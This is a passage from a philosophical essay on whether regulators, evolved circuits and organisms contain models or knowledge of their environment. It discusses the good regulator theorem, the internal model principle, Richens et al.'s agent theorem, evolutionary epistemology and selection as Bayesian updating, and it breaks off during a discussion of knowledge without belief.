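Both philosophers discuss the engine's varying speed, but the equation also contains g, which is constant. Gravity on the moon is about a sixth as strong as on Earth, so the arms would reach any given angle at about 40% of the usual speed, and the engine would run much too slowly. As with the curl of the thermostat's strip, a change in the angle could come from a change in either the background feature or the tracked one. So even if Bechtel is right that the governor represents speed, it exploits gravity without representing it.

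### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* to have changed the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory". They conclude that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator.

One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. S is the set of possible events in the system outside the hunter's brain, such as the paths the bird might take. R is the set of possible events in the regulator, here the brain. An event from each set together determine an outcome in a third set, Z, such as a hit or a miss. Conant and Ashby measure success by how little the outcome varies, using its entropy:

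H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

H(Z) is 0 bits if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h from S to R, so it always does the same thing when the system is in the same state.

To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes does r₁ and sometimes r₂ when the system is in state s, and that these lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. We could lower the entropy by making the regulator choose the response that leads to the likelier outcome slightly more often. For example, going from a 50–50 split to a 60–40 split lowers the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.97. This contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. So every response that an optimal regulator makes to s must lead to the same outcome, and it could drop all but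 one of them without doing worse. A regulator that has done this for every state has exactly one response per state, and that list of responses is h.

"Model" here means only that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state. A heater that is on in cold weather and off in warm weather counts as a model of the weather. The function can be constant, so if leaving the heater on all year happened to give the steadiest result, a heater stuck on would count as a model too. Richens and colleagues object to the theorem on this ground and do not regard a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

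Even in this thin sense, the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and call these unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that Conant and Ashby's title therefore overstates what they proved.

### Wentworth's criticism and repair

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that Conant and Ashby's claim is "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them. Their proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. A regulator that only copied its input to its output could count as a model.

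A commenter under *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* adds that low entropy need not be good. If a city's streets tend to fill with garbage, a regulator can get a very predictable outcome by doing nothing. Another commenter replies that "good" here means good at keeping things regular, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed otherwise. But selection favors high scores rather than regularity. The best of Thompson's starting circuits held its output at a constant 5 volts, so the output had zero entropy, but the circuit could not tell the tones apart.

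Wentworth first gives the regulator only some observations, from which it could work out the system's state. The simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it worked out the state and then chose an action. However, a table listing the right action for each observation would behave the same way without working out the state. Wentworth therefore adds a second stage to show that a regulator must actually contain a model.

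Imagine a sailor who reads a thick folder of weather reports on shore and takes one note aboard. Later the captain names a port, and the sailor has to choose a course to suit the winds. If the captain always names the same port, the note need only give a course. If the captain might name any of fifty ports, the note has to contain whatever the folder revealed about the winds that could matter for any of them. Wentworth's theorem needs four conditions:

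- The regulator makes the best decisions it can, given its information.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to keep something from the first stage until it decides.
- It keeps as little as possible without making worse decisions.
- The later information can set enough different tasks. Whenever two early observations support different probabilities for the state of the system, at least one task must call for different decisions.

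Under these conditions, the regulator keeps information equivalent to the probability distribution P(S | X), the probabilities of the system's possible states S given the early observations X. If two folders support the same probabilities for the winds, the best course to every port is the same, so a note that distinguished the folders would contain unnecessary information. The notes have to differ when the probabilities do, because the best course to at least one port will then be different. For simplicity, Wentworth assumes that there is only one best strategy. The theorem does not determine how the regulator encodes the probabilities, just as the sailor could write the note in any language.

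This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. But few products of selection are optimal or store the bare minimum, and many have only one task. Thompson's circuit has to keep some trace of its recent input, but only enough to choose between an output of 0 or 5 volts.

### A lamp that varies and a lamp that does not

If the wind always blew from the west, the sailor's note would not need to contain any information. A case with two states shows why. A robot passes a lamp at the start of a corridor and comes to a fork at the end, where it can no longer see the lamp. Food is on the left if the lamp was red and on the right if it was green, and the two colors are equally common.

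Suppose that nothing about the robot at the fork depends on the color it passed. It then turns left with the same probability, q, in both cases, and its chance of finding food is

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½.

No choice of q improves on this. But a robot can find the food every time if it has a single internal switch that the red lamp turns on and the green lamp turns off.

Now suppose the lamp is always red. A robot that always turns left finds the food every time and needs no switch. It still exploits the location of the food, but nothing inside it has to correspond to that location.

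Most real features lie between these extremes. If the lamp is red with probability p, and p is at least ½, always turning left succeeds with probability p. Suppose that the energy use and weight of a perfect switch hurt the robot as much as a drop of c in its probability of success. Selection then favors the switch only if 1 − p is greater than c. If c is 0.05, selection favors the switch when the lamp is green more than one time in twenty.

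Even a feature that varies doesn't need a counterpart inside the robot. On seeing red, the robot could move to the left wall and follow it to the fork, where a simple reflex would turn it toward the nearer wall. On seeing green, it could do the same with the right wall. The robot's position then replaces the switch, which fits Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model. The argument establishes that something at the fork must differ with the lamp's color, either in the robot or in its relation to the corridor.

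### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham set out in 1976, is control theory's version of the claim that good control requires a model. It applies to a controller that completely removes the error caused by a continuing disturbance, and still does so after small changes in the system it controls. Such a controller must contain a part that can generate the same pattern as the disturbance.

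Suppose that a car's cruise control makes the extra throttle equal to k times the gap between the target speed and the actual speed. If a long hill needs extra throttle u, the car settles at the speed where

k × gap = u, so gap = u / k.

The gap cannot close completely, because without a gap there would be no extra throttle. An integrator solves this by adding up the gap over time. If the throttle depends on the running total, the throttle keeps rising until the gap is zero, and the total then stays at the value the hill requires. A part that can hold any steady value is, in the principle's sense, a model of a steady disturbance. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls regularly, as waves do, the controller would need a part that can oscillate at the same frequency.

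Watt's governor has no integrator. A heavier load needs a wider valve opening, but the valve opens wider only if the arms drop, and the arms drop only if the engine slows. The governor therefore holds the speed only approximately constant, and the principle does not apply to approximate control. Conant and Ashby consider regulators that respond to errors inferior to those that respond to the causes of errors. In their example, a cow's brain increases heat production if the blood cools, but nerves in the skin usually sense cold air earlier, so the body can respond before the blood has cooled.

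The cruise control seems to need a part that corresponds to the slope because the slope is constant only during one climb, and the next road may be steeper. If the car only drove up one hill, an engineer could add u to the throttle at the factory and leave out the integrator. Selection can do the same with any feature that stays constant throughout the run, as it did when it gave the walking robot longer strides on the left. So whether a feature needs an internal counterpart depends on how it varies across all the conditions in which the product has to succeed, not just during one trial.

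In the internal model principle, a model is a part that behaves like a simplified copy of something outside. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri et al., 2025) connects this to a different notion, in which a system has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its states as beliefs that it updates on evidence. Virgo and colleagues describe the result as showing that being a model, in roughly the first sense, implies having one in the second. The result relies on the principle's assumptions and also requires the controller to observe everything about the system it controls, which animals and robots rarely can.

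### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues drop that requirement and prove a result that covers every good regulator. They assume that time passes in discrete steps and that nothing happens by chance. The agent's internal state determines its action. That action and the environment's current state determine the environment's next state and what the agent senses. The agent's current state and what it senses determine its next state.

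An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. For a thermostat, these might be all the combinations in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is some non-empty set K of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. For each internal state x of the agent, the observer can then define

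ψ(x) = the set of environment states y for which (x, y) is in K,

and interpret the agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of these states.

These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. If the agent and environment are in K now, they will be in K at the next step, so the environment's next state will be among those that K pairs with the agent's next state. The new belief therefore allows for everything that the old belief, the action and the sensor reading leave possible, although it may be vaguer. Because every combination in K is good, the agent always "believes" that its goal is met. Virgo and colleagues show that the converse also holds, so being a good regulator is equivalent to having an interpretation of this kind.

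The result is so general because its definition of a model requires so little. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute to it one unchanging belief, that it and the door are in one of the good combinations. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects is at the other extreme, since the beliefs an observer attributes to her change with what she finds out.

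A model of gravity in the Watt governor would be trivial in the same way. If the observer includes the strength of gravity in the environment's state, K can contain only combinations in which gravity is strong enough for the governor to work. The observer can then attribute to every angle of the arms the belief that gravity is in that range, and could call this belief false on the moon. But another observer could leave gravity out of the description and find no false belief about gravity. Virgo and colleagues accept that such models belong to the observer as much as to the system, but add that the patterns in the system's behavior that permit the interpretation are real.

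### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind look for a model that does not depend on an observer's choice of interpretation. They study agents that can pursue many goals on request, and ask what we can infer about the environment from an agent's policy, the rule that gives its action for each goal and history.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can reach any of them from any other, that at least two actions are available, and that the probability of each result of each action never changes. The agent observes the state fully and does not act at random. It also has to be competent. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, someone who has only the agent's policy can estimate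 P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 when n = 101 and within about 0.03 when n = 401.

We can extract these estimates by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose we want to know how often a push opens a sticky door. We ask the agent to push the door 100 times and aim for one of two results, either at most 30 openings or more than 30. Its first action shows which result it is aiming for, and a competent agent aims for the likelier one. We then repeat the offer with other cut-offs. If the agent switches its choice at around 70, the door opens on about 70% of pushes.

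Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behavior, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The researchers also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the next step need not contain a model, and that its policy may contain no information about the probabilities.

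The theorem is compatible with the example of the lamp, although the probabilities that the policy reveals are constant, because the goals vary. A robot that always walks straight across a sloping floor needs only one pattern of strides. But a robot that can walk to any spot on request has to correct its course differently when it goes uphill, downhill or across, and someone could work out the slope from these corrections. Varied tasks can therefore leave detailed information about a background feature in the product, even if the feature never changes. But this information is in the rule that connects goals to actions, and the rule would stay the same if someone leveled the floor.

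Thompson's circuit had a single task, so the theorem does not apply to it. For agents the theorem does cover, Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy contains a model. They do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, and they draw no deeper conclusion about what the agent knows. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to environments that are not fully observed.

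### How selection can favor internal structure

A model may be necessary for a task, or merely helpful, but a selection process still has to find it. Arnold, Suzuki and Arita (2015), in *Selection for Representation in Higher-Order Adaptation*, start from the observation that neural networks evolved on computers usually have no parts that clearly correspond to particular things in their surroundings. They explain this with four mappings, in which S now stands for stimuli and R for responses:

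- Behavior, B: S → R, gives a response to each stimulus.
- Learning, B′: (S, B) → B, changes the behavior in response to a stimulus.
- The environment, E: R → S, gives the next stimulus after each response.
- Environmental change, E′: (R, E) → E, replaces one environment with another, sometimes because of what the organism did.

A lower-case letter denotes the physical implementation of each mapping. Many different brains, b, can produce the same behavior, B. An organism's success depends on what it does, so selection on behavior alone does not favor one of these brains over another unless one is faster or uses less energy. A brain with parts that match parts of the world may well be slower or use more energy.

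A single change in the world, such as a blocked path, can alter the right response to many stimuli at once. If one part of an organism's brain corresponds to the part of the world that changed, the organism can learn all the new responses through a small adjustment there. Selection for learning, B′, therefore indirectly favors a brain, b, whose structure matches the changeable parts of the environment.

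Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with an environment represented by an image of three overlapping shapes. Each stimulus is a point in the image, and the organism must answer 0 if the point is dark and 1 if it is light. One organism produces the right answers with four square tiles placed side by side. Another overlays three shapes like those in the environment. Their answers are identical, so selection on behavior cannot favor either. If the shapes in the environment then move, the second organism can slide its own shapes to match, while the first would have to cut up its tiles.

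A third organism could match any image using individual pixels, but it would have too many possibilities to search. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels. If each of three known shapes can be in any of 100 positions, there are at most a million arrangements.

They tested the idea by evolving neural networks to collect food. In some runs, they scrambled the connection between a network's outputs and its body's movements, so each new network had to learn how to move by trying outputs and registering where its body went. In other runs, the connection was fixed and the networks had no means of learning. The networks that had to learn evolved more compact circuits, which varied less from run to run. Their left and right halves were nearly mirror images, unlike those of the other networks. Some of their neurons also specialized. One responded positively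 when a step forward was a good move and negatively when a left turn was. The results fit the theory, but they could be due to either the need to learn or the extra machinery for learning, because the other networks had neither.

Animals' learning shows similar signs of past selection. A rat easily learns to press a lever for food or to jump to avoid a shock, but it is nearly impossible to teach it to jump for food or to press a lever to avoid a shock. Rats in the wild often get food by handling things and never by jumping. A sick rat will also avoid a food that it ate hours earlier, but will not associate the sickness with a bell or a light. Arnold and colleagues say that the rat's brain "expresses valid presuppositions" about the world, but that we have little reason to think the rat has access to these facts. The facts are constant, and the rule by which the rat's behavior changes reflects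 them, just as a rule in the many-goal robot reflects the constant slope.

Arnold and colleagues reserve the term "mental representation" for structure that an individual acquires by learning. They argue that selection for a second level of learning, B″: (S, B′) → B′, which changes how the organism learns, favors this kind of structure. Their example is a maze that the psychologist Edward Tolman used with rats. Three paths of different lengths lead to food, and the two shorter ones join before they reach it. A rat explores the maze and later finds the shortest path blocked. If the block is before the junction, the middle path is still open, but if it is after the junction, only the longest path is open. A rat that goes straight to the shortest open path has learned from seeing the block once. It could do this only because exploring the maze had changed what it would learn from seeing the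 block.

In a simulation of this task by Arnold and colleagues, networks evolved that stored each maze's layout in their connections or activity. Every observed solution relied on second-order learning. The researchers had made this easier by supplying building blocks modeled on the rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, and they acknowledge that their results do not rule out a simpler solution.

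Another simulation, without ready-made structure, comes closer to directly comparing features that vary with features that do not. Each agent had to predict the actions of a partner whose hidden "mental state" was a short string of bits. When the partner's bits changed one at a time during an interaction, the evolved networks used small, separate sets of connections for individual bits, where the experimenters could read or alter single bits. When the bits stayed the same throughout the interaction, the networks still learned to predict the partner, but without this neat correspondence between connections and bits. The fixed bits still differed from the background features of Thompson's chip, because the networks had to learn them during the interaction.

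Correspondence is less than full representation, and Arnold and colleagues leave open whether it is enough for a part to have meaning. Correspondence can also arise outside any individual organism. Arnold and colleagues cite a simulation by Anton Crombach and Paulien Hogeweg (2008) in which the environment changed in a repeating cycle. The genomes evolved so that mutations at one or a few places were enough to adapt the organisms to the next phase. This structure, which Crombach and Hogeweg called an "evolutionary sensor", tracked the environment across generations through changes in the genomes.

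## The claim that adaptation is itself knowledge

A fish's fin suits water, though none of these theorems requires the fin to contain a model of water. Several biologists and philosophers have regarded this kind of fit as knowledge, or as something close to it. Most of them would deny that knowing a feature requires representing it, at least if representing it means having a separate internal state that stands for it. They disagree about what has the knowledge.

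### Lorenz on fins and forms of thought

The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that space, time and causality are forms that the mind brings to experience, and that nobody can find out whether things in themselves conform to them. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941) that these forms have a natural origin. A fin suits water before the fish hatches, and a hoof suits the steppe before the horse is born, because each evolved in dealing with its environment. Lorenz argues that our ways of perceiving and thinking suit the world before we have any experience of it for the same reason.

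Fish, reptiles, birds, mammals and crayfish, among others, developed fins independently, which Lorenz attributes to the properties of water. He also stresses that this kind of fit can be rough, like a newspaper photograph that looks accurate until someone examines its dots with a magnifying glass. Our inborn notions of space and causality serve well in daily life but break down in nuclear physics, so he calls them working hypotheses.

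Lorenz uses the fin there to illustrate how an inherited organ can fit something that the individual has never met. He does not call the fin itself knowledge, which he seems to attribute to animals with nervous systems. *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* gives the example of female sticklebacks that respond to a male's red belly without having learned to, "as if" they knew beforehand that a red belly marks a suitable mate. By the time of *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965), Lorenz was describing heredity as a mechanism for acquiring information, which gives the chromosomes a larger role.

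### Campbell on blind variation

According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, the psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term "evolutionary epistemology" and was the first to analyze the whole range of knowledge processes, from genetic mutation to scientific model-building. In each process, one mechanism produces variants blindly and another retains the ones that work.

Riegler (2008), in *Natural or Internal Selection?*, quotes Campbell's requirement that blind variations be independent of the environmental conditions in which they occur. Such variations need not be random. A thief who tries every combination of a bicycle lock in order, from 000 to 999, is varying blindly, but a locksmith who feels for a slight click is not. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, which supports Campbell's view, traces such foresight, and eventually all knowledge, to earlier blind trials.

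Campbell's scheme describes how knowledge is gained more clearly than who has it. On the natural reading, the knowledge ends up in whatever retains it, such as a genome, a memory or a scientific literature. For example, the thief remembers the combination, but his method has not changed.

Riegler doubts that selection deserves so much of the credit. He borrows the analogy of a school that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The entrance test explains why everyone in the class can read, but no child learned to read by taking it. This is a good objection to a single round of selection. But each later round starts from the survivors, so selection affects which variants arise as well as which remain.

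### Popper on trees that expect gravity

Popper (2001), in *All Life is Problem Solving*, goes further than Lorenz and concludes that all adaptations are kinds of knowledge. His argument, from a 1989 lecture, begins with a dog that knows its master comes home at about six. Popper answers the objection that "knows" is only a metaphor by pointing out that we also say a dog has a nose. That is literally true, because the dog's nose and ours descend from the nose of a common ancestor. He proposes that something in the dog, presumably its brain, has a function that is related by descent to human knowledge in the same way.

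Popper then extends the claim to plants, saying that trees know they may find water by pushing their roots deeper and that flowers know when to open. He does not mean that they are aware of anything. Much of our own knowledge consists of expectations that we discover only when they turn out to be wrong, as when he almost fell at the bottom of a staircase because he had expected another step.

The argument from descent is much weaker for trees than for dogs. People and dogs inherited their brains from an ancestor that had one, but the last common ancestor of people and trees was a single cell. Popper would have to show that this cell already had whatever human knowledge and a tree's adaptations have in common. He says that knowledge is as old as life, but he infers this from the premise that adaptation is knowledge, so it cannot support that premise.

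Popper also distinguishes long-term from short-term knowledge. He counts an apple tree's adaptation to gravity and the seasons as long-term knowledge, and its response to passing events, as when a gust of wind brings down a ripe apple, as short-term. This is close to the distinction between background and tracked features, although the seasons vary and the tree responds to them. Popper thinks long-term knowledge has to come first. A goose that sees a fox can save itself only because its eyes suit a world with daylight, visible enemies and room to escape. He concludes that eyes could never have evolved without a rich, unconscious knowledge of such conditions.

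Popper is right that an eye depends on conditions that it does not detect, just as a thermostat depends on the difference between its two metals. But the eye could evolve because those conditions existed, without anything knowing about them first. Popper's own story of the first light-sensitive organ, which he takes from the biochemical theory of Günter Wächtershäuser, requires only a sunlit sea and a lucky accident. Some bacteria began to feed on sunlight, which can also kill. Many that rose to the surface of the sea died, but one happened to have the chemistry for sensing light as well as feeding on it, because the two kinds of chemistry are closely related.

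Popper accepts that knowledge must be able to go wrong. He says a tree's knowledge of gravity would be mistaken if someone put the tree in a rocket whose engines had stopped. But it is hard to say what the mistake would be. When Popper expected one more step on the staircase, he could tell us what he had expected. The tree might have expected a steady downward pull, or it might have expected to stay on the ground. Both expectations would fail in the rocket, and nothing in the tree favors one over the other.

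In these lectures, the organism has the knowledge, even if it is unaware of it. By contrast, the "knowledge without a knower" in Popper's 1968 paper exists in books. Popper compares human theories to a spider's web, which exists apart from the animal once produced. He did not extend this comparison to genomes, but a genome could be regarded as an unread book, like his example of logarithm tables.

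### Deutsch on information that persists

The physicist David Deutsch applies the idea to genes. In the conversation *Finding Our Way*, he defines knowledge as information that tends to stay physically instantiated. In his example, a scientist writes down several speculations, throws away all but one, and publishes that one in a journal, where other scientists study and repeat it. The sequence of base pairs in a useful gene also causes itself to be copied, so it is knowledge too. The Wolf Report's *Knowledge*, a newsletter post that explains Deutsch's definition, adds that such knowledge needs no knower, since DNA carries it and until recently nobody knew it.

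This definition separates knowledge from truth. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain may circulate for decades even though nothing in it is true. Deutsch's defenders could answer that the letter contains knowledge of how to get people to copy it. It exploits their superstition without mentioning it. On this view, information can count as knowledge because it exploits a feature, even if no part of it represents that feature.

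But the definition requires only that the information persists, so it doesn't settle what the information is about. Thompson's string of 1,800 bits kept being copied because it scored well on one corner of one chip, so it qualifies as knowledge. It might be knowledge about the tones, the silicon or the scoring equipment, since the string would have disappeared if any of these had been different enough.

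### Selection in the form of Bayes' rule

The mathematical version of the claim is that selection follows the same rule as a person who learns from evidence. Suppose that a population contains several variants and that offspring are copies of their parents. If a variant's fitness is its average number of offspring, then

new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness.

If three variants have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitnesses of 1, 2 and 4, their mean fitness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9.

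| Variant | Old share | Fitness | Share × fitness | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.42 |

(The new shares are rounded, and each is the fourth column divided by 1.9.)

Bayes' rule says how the probability of a hypothesis H should change when evidence E arrives:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

Suppose a mechanic is working out why a car won't start. She gives probability 0.5 to the battery, 0.3 to the starter motor and 0.2 to the fuel pump. She then hears a noise that she would expect in 10% of cases with a bad battery, 20% with a bad starter and 40% with a bad pump. The overall probability of the noise is 0.19, and her new probabilities are 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. These match the new shares because only the ratios of the fitnesses matter, and the fitnesses and the percentages are both in the ratio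 1:2:4.

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matches the terms of the replicator equation to those of Bayes' rule. The old shares correspond to the initial probabilities, fitness to the evidence, and mean fitness to P(E). Harper says the population obtains information about the environment in this way, so for him the population holds that information, rather than any single organism.

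The match is imperfect because a variant's fitness can depend on how common it is, as when predators have not yet learned to spot a rare color. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood of a hypothesis does not depend on its prior probability. Cosma Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) therefore treats Bayesian updating as an especially simple case of selection, one that also lacks mutation. Neither rule can introduce anything new, so a variant with a share of zero stays at zero, as does the probability of a fault that the mechanic has ruled out completely.

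In *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, John Campbell (2016; not the psychologist) draws the strongest conclusion, that natural selection literally is Bayesian inference and accumulates knowledge. On his account, an organism's genes are a model of its surroundings and supply its initial beliefs, and its body embodies beliefs that it revises during its life. A chick that hatches with thick down would start out with something like the belief that nights are cold. Campbell relies partly on Conant and Ashby's theorem, which proves much less than he needs. He also builds on the equations of the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank, but in *Natural selection. V* (2012) Frank considers the comparison with Bayes little more than a matching of labels so far.

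A device that Campbell himself describes shows that a process can fit the equation without knowing anything. For a lecture in 1877, the statistician Francis Galton built a box with three compartments. Beads in the top compartment represented the traits of the parents. They fell into the middle compartment, where a curved partition diverted some of them out of sight to represent deaths. The rest settled at the bottom as the next generation. Statisticians now use the same device to teach Bayes' theorem, because the beads end up distributed as the theorem requires. But the box has no beliefs, and the beads are not evidence to it.

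The two numbers also measure different things. The mechanic's 0.42 is her probability that the fuel pump is faulty, which is either true or false. Variant C is not a claim, so its 0.42 share of the population is not the probability that something is true. Someone could supply a claim, such as "C is the best variant here", but the shares would still follow from the number of offspring rather than from treating that claim as a hypothesis.

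### What the gain in bits measures

Harper and others measure the gain from an update by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the new shares with the old:

gain = Σ new share × log₂(new share / old share).

For the three variants this is

0.263 × log₂(0.263 / 0.5) + 0.316 × log₂(0.316 / 0.3) + 0.421 × log₂(0.421 / 0.2) ≈ 0.23 bits.

Frank explains the number in terms of codes. Suppose that a clerk picks individuals at random from the new population and reports the variant of each in 1s and 0s. An efficient code gives common variants short labels and rare ones longer labels. If the clerk uses a code designed for the old shares, each report takes about 1.79 bits on average. With a code designed for the new shares, it takes about 1.56 bits. The difference is the gain of 0.23 bits. (These are averages over long messages, so they need not be whole numbers.)

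The gain therefore measures how much the shares changed, weighted in a particular way. It does not mean that the population has become less varied. An individual's variant is harder to guess after this round of selection than before, when a code designed for the old shares would have needed only 1.49 bits per report.

If the fitnesses stay the same, C will eventually take over. The divergence between the original population and one that consists entirely of C is log₂(1 / 0.2), or about 2.3 bits. That figure depends only on C's original share, so it would be the same whether C differed from the others by one mutation or by the whole design of an eye.

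Frank also relates the gain to fitness. In the example, the average of log₂(fitness) rises by 0.46, from 0.70 to 1.16. He proves that this increase always equals the divergence of the new shares from the old plus the divergence of the old shares from the new, each about 0.23 bits here. He takes this to show that selection causes populations to accumulate information about their environment.

### Which variant works, and why

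No property of the environment appears in any of these formulas. Suppose A, B and C are circuits on the bench next to the PC, and the fitness of each is the number of copies a genetic algorithm makes of it. C might be the fittest because it picks up the PC's radio waves, or because it runs well in the PC's warmth. In both cases, its share goes from 0.2 to 0.42 and the gain is 0.23 bits. Someone who saw only the shares could tell that C works best but not why.

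Frank acknowledges that the particular environmental challenges do not enter into the expressions, and says that a measure must leave them out to apply to every case. But this omission makes his phrase "information about the environment" ambiguous. The shares respond to the environment's overall effect on each variant, so they carry information about that effect, but not necessarily about the waves as opposed to the warmth.

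The shares alone do not show that C has any useful property. A landslide could produce the same shares among three equally good variants by killing more of some than of others. *Replicator equations and the principle of minimal production of information* (2009) states that changes in the shares "literally mean the production of information". By that standard, the landslide also produces 0.23 bits. Frank avoids this consequence by separating selection from other causes of change, but doing so requires already knowing the cause.

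Adding up the gains does not measure how much a population knows, either. Suppose the environment changes after the first round, so that A now has a fitness of 4, B of 2 and C of 1. One more round returns the shares to exactly their original values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, although the population gained about 0.23 bits in each round.

Frank tries to recover some meaning by relating bits to a measurable trait. For small changes that a trait's average describes fully, he shows that

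rise in mean log fitness = F × (change in the average)²,

where F, the Fisher information, measures how much one observation reveals about the average. If wing lengths in a flock follow a bell curve with a fixed spread, F is 1 divided by their variance. With a variance of 16 square millimetres, a 2-millimetre increase in the average gives a rise of 4/16, or 0.25, using natural logarithms. The information now concerns wing length. It still doesn't say whether longer wings helped the birds to escape hawks or to cross the sea.

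### What the structure of a variant adds

Defenders can reply that the further information is in the detailed structure of the organisms and circuits that selection keeps, not in their shares of the population. For example, a circuit that exploits radio waves has something that serves as an aerial, which a circuit that exploits warmth may lack. John Campbell similarly locates the model in the genes rather than in the numbers of organisms that carry them.

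This reply is partly correct. An engineer who had never seen the sea could learn a good deal about water from a fin. Her inference would be safer if she knew, as Lorenz observed, that unrelated animals developed fins, because the shape is then unlikely to be an accident of one animal's ancestry. Without such comparisons, she could easily go wrong. Riegler points out that giraffes have only seven neck bones, as dolphins do, because nearly all mammals have seven. That number reflects the giraffe's ancestry, so she could not use it to work out what the savanna is like.

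The larger difficulty is that a structure can carry information about far too many things. A fish's fin suits the density of water, but it would be useless if the oceans froze. From a working fin one can therefore also infer that the planet is not too far from its sun, that the fish gets enough oxygen to move the fin, and that no predator has wiped out its kind. If every such inference counts as knowledge, the fish knows something about its planet's distance from the sun. The fin would also suit any other liquid that has the same density and flows in the same way, so it carries no more information about water than about that liquid.

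Defenders need to narrow the claim, and they can do so by asking what would have made selection produce a different structure. In a denser liquid, selection might have produced a different fin. With much less oxygen, the fish would have died out, so the details of the fin reveal little about oxygen. This test also separates the slope under the walking robot from the chemistry of its battery, which any gait would have needed. Sober's distinction between "selection for" and "selection of" helps to exclude traits that spread only because they accompanied useful ones.

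Even so, the test leaves several candidates, since a change in the sea's temperature or saltiness would also affect the fin by changing the water's density. Thompson's circuit is a harder case. A different piece of silicon would probably have led to a different string of bits, so the string carries information about the chip, but Thompson could not work out from it which electrical effect the circuit used.

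The test also compares histories of selection that never happened. A biologist could run a version of it by collecting fins from liquids of different densities, and an engineer could do so by evolving circuits on many chips. They could then say what a particular fin or string indicates. The fish has only its own fin, and nothing in the fish makes the comparison.

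## Whether knowledge requires belief or representation

Most epistemologists would deny that a fish knows anything about water just because its fin suits it, since a fin is not a belief. They can support this with a short argument, which would rule out all knowledge without representation:

1. Anyone who knows that something is so believes that it is so.
2. A belief has content, meaning that the world has to be a certain way for the belief to be true.
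3. Only a representation has content.
4. So anyone who knows that something is so represents it as being so.

If the argument is sound, a robot whose strides suit a sloping floor cannot know that the floor slopes unless something in the robot represents the slope. The second and third steps raise few problems. Papineau, whose teleosemantics derives content from biological function, treats beliefs as representations that convey how things are. Hopes and conjectures also have content, but they leave open whether things are that way. Most of the dispute is about the first step.

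Philosophers who disagree about much else accept that knowledge requires belief. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, rejects analyzing knowledge as belief plus further conditions, but holds that anyone who knows something believes it. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, argue that knowledge involves a fit between mind and world, and that the mind of someone who doesn't believe a truth fails to fit the world on that point. But Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, complain that most epistemologists treat the requirement as obvious and wait for counterexamples.

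Knowledge without belief may still require representation. McGinn, in *Analysis of Perceptual Knowledge*, says that he can know there is a bird in the sky by seeing it, without forming any belief, and that many animals know things without having beliefs. But he still requires a psychological state analogous to belief, in this case an experience, that matches the world. An experience that might have failed to match the world is a representation. Zeno Vendler, whom Rose and Schaffer cite, suggested that knowledge relates a person to a fact, not to a proposition or any other representation of it. This is a claim about what the person knows, though, and she may still need an internal representation to be related to the fact in the right way.

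### Radford's hesitant examinee

The philosopher Colin Radford described the best-known counterexample to the first step in 1966, and Ambardekar retells it in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*. Jean, a French Canadian, sincerely says he knows no English history, but Tom quizzes him on it anyway. Jean needs prompting and feels he is guessing, yet he gets many of the dates right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth I. Radford thinks Jean knew the date but did not believe it.

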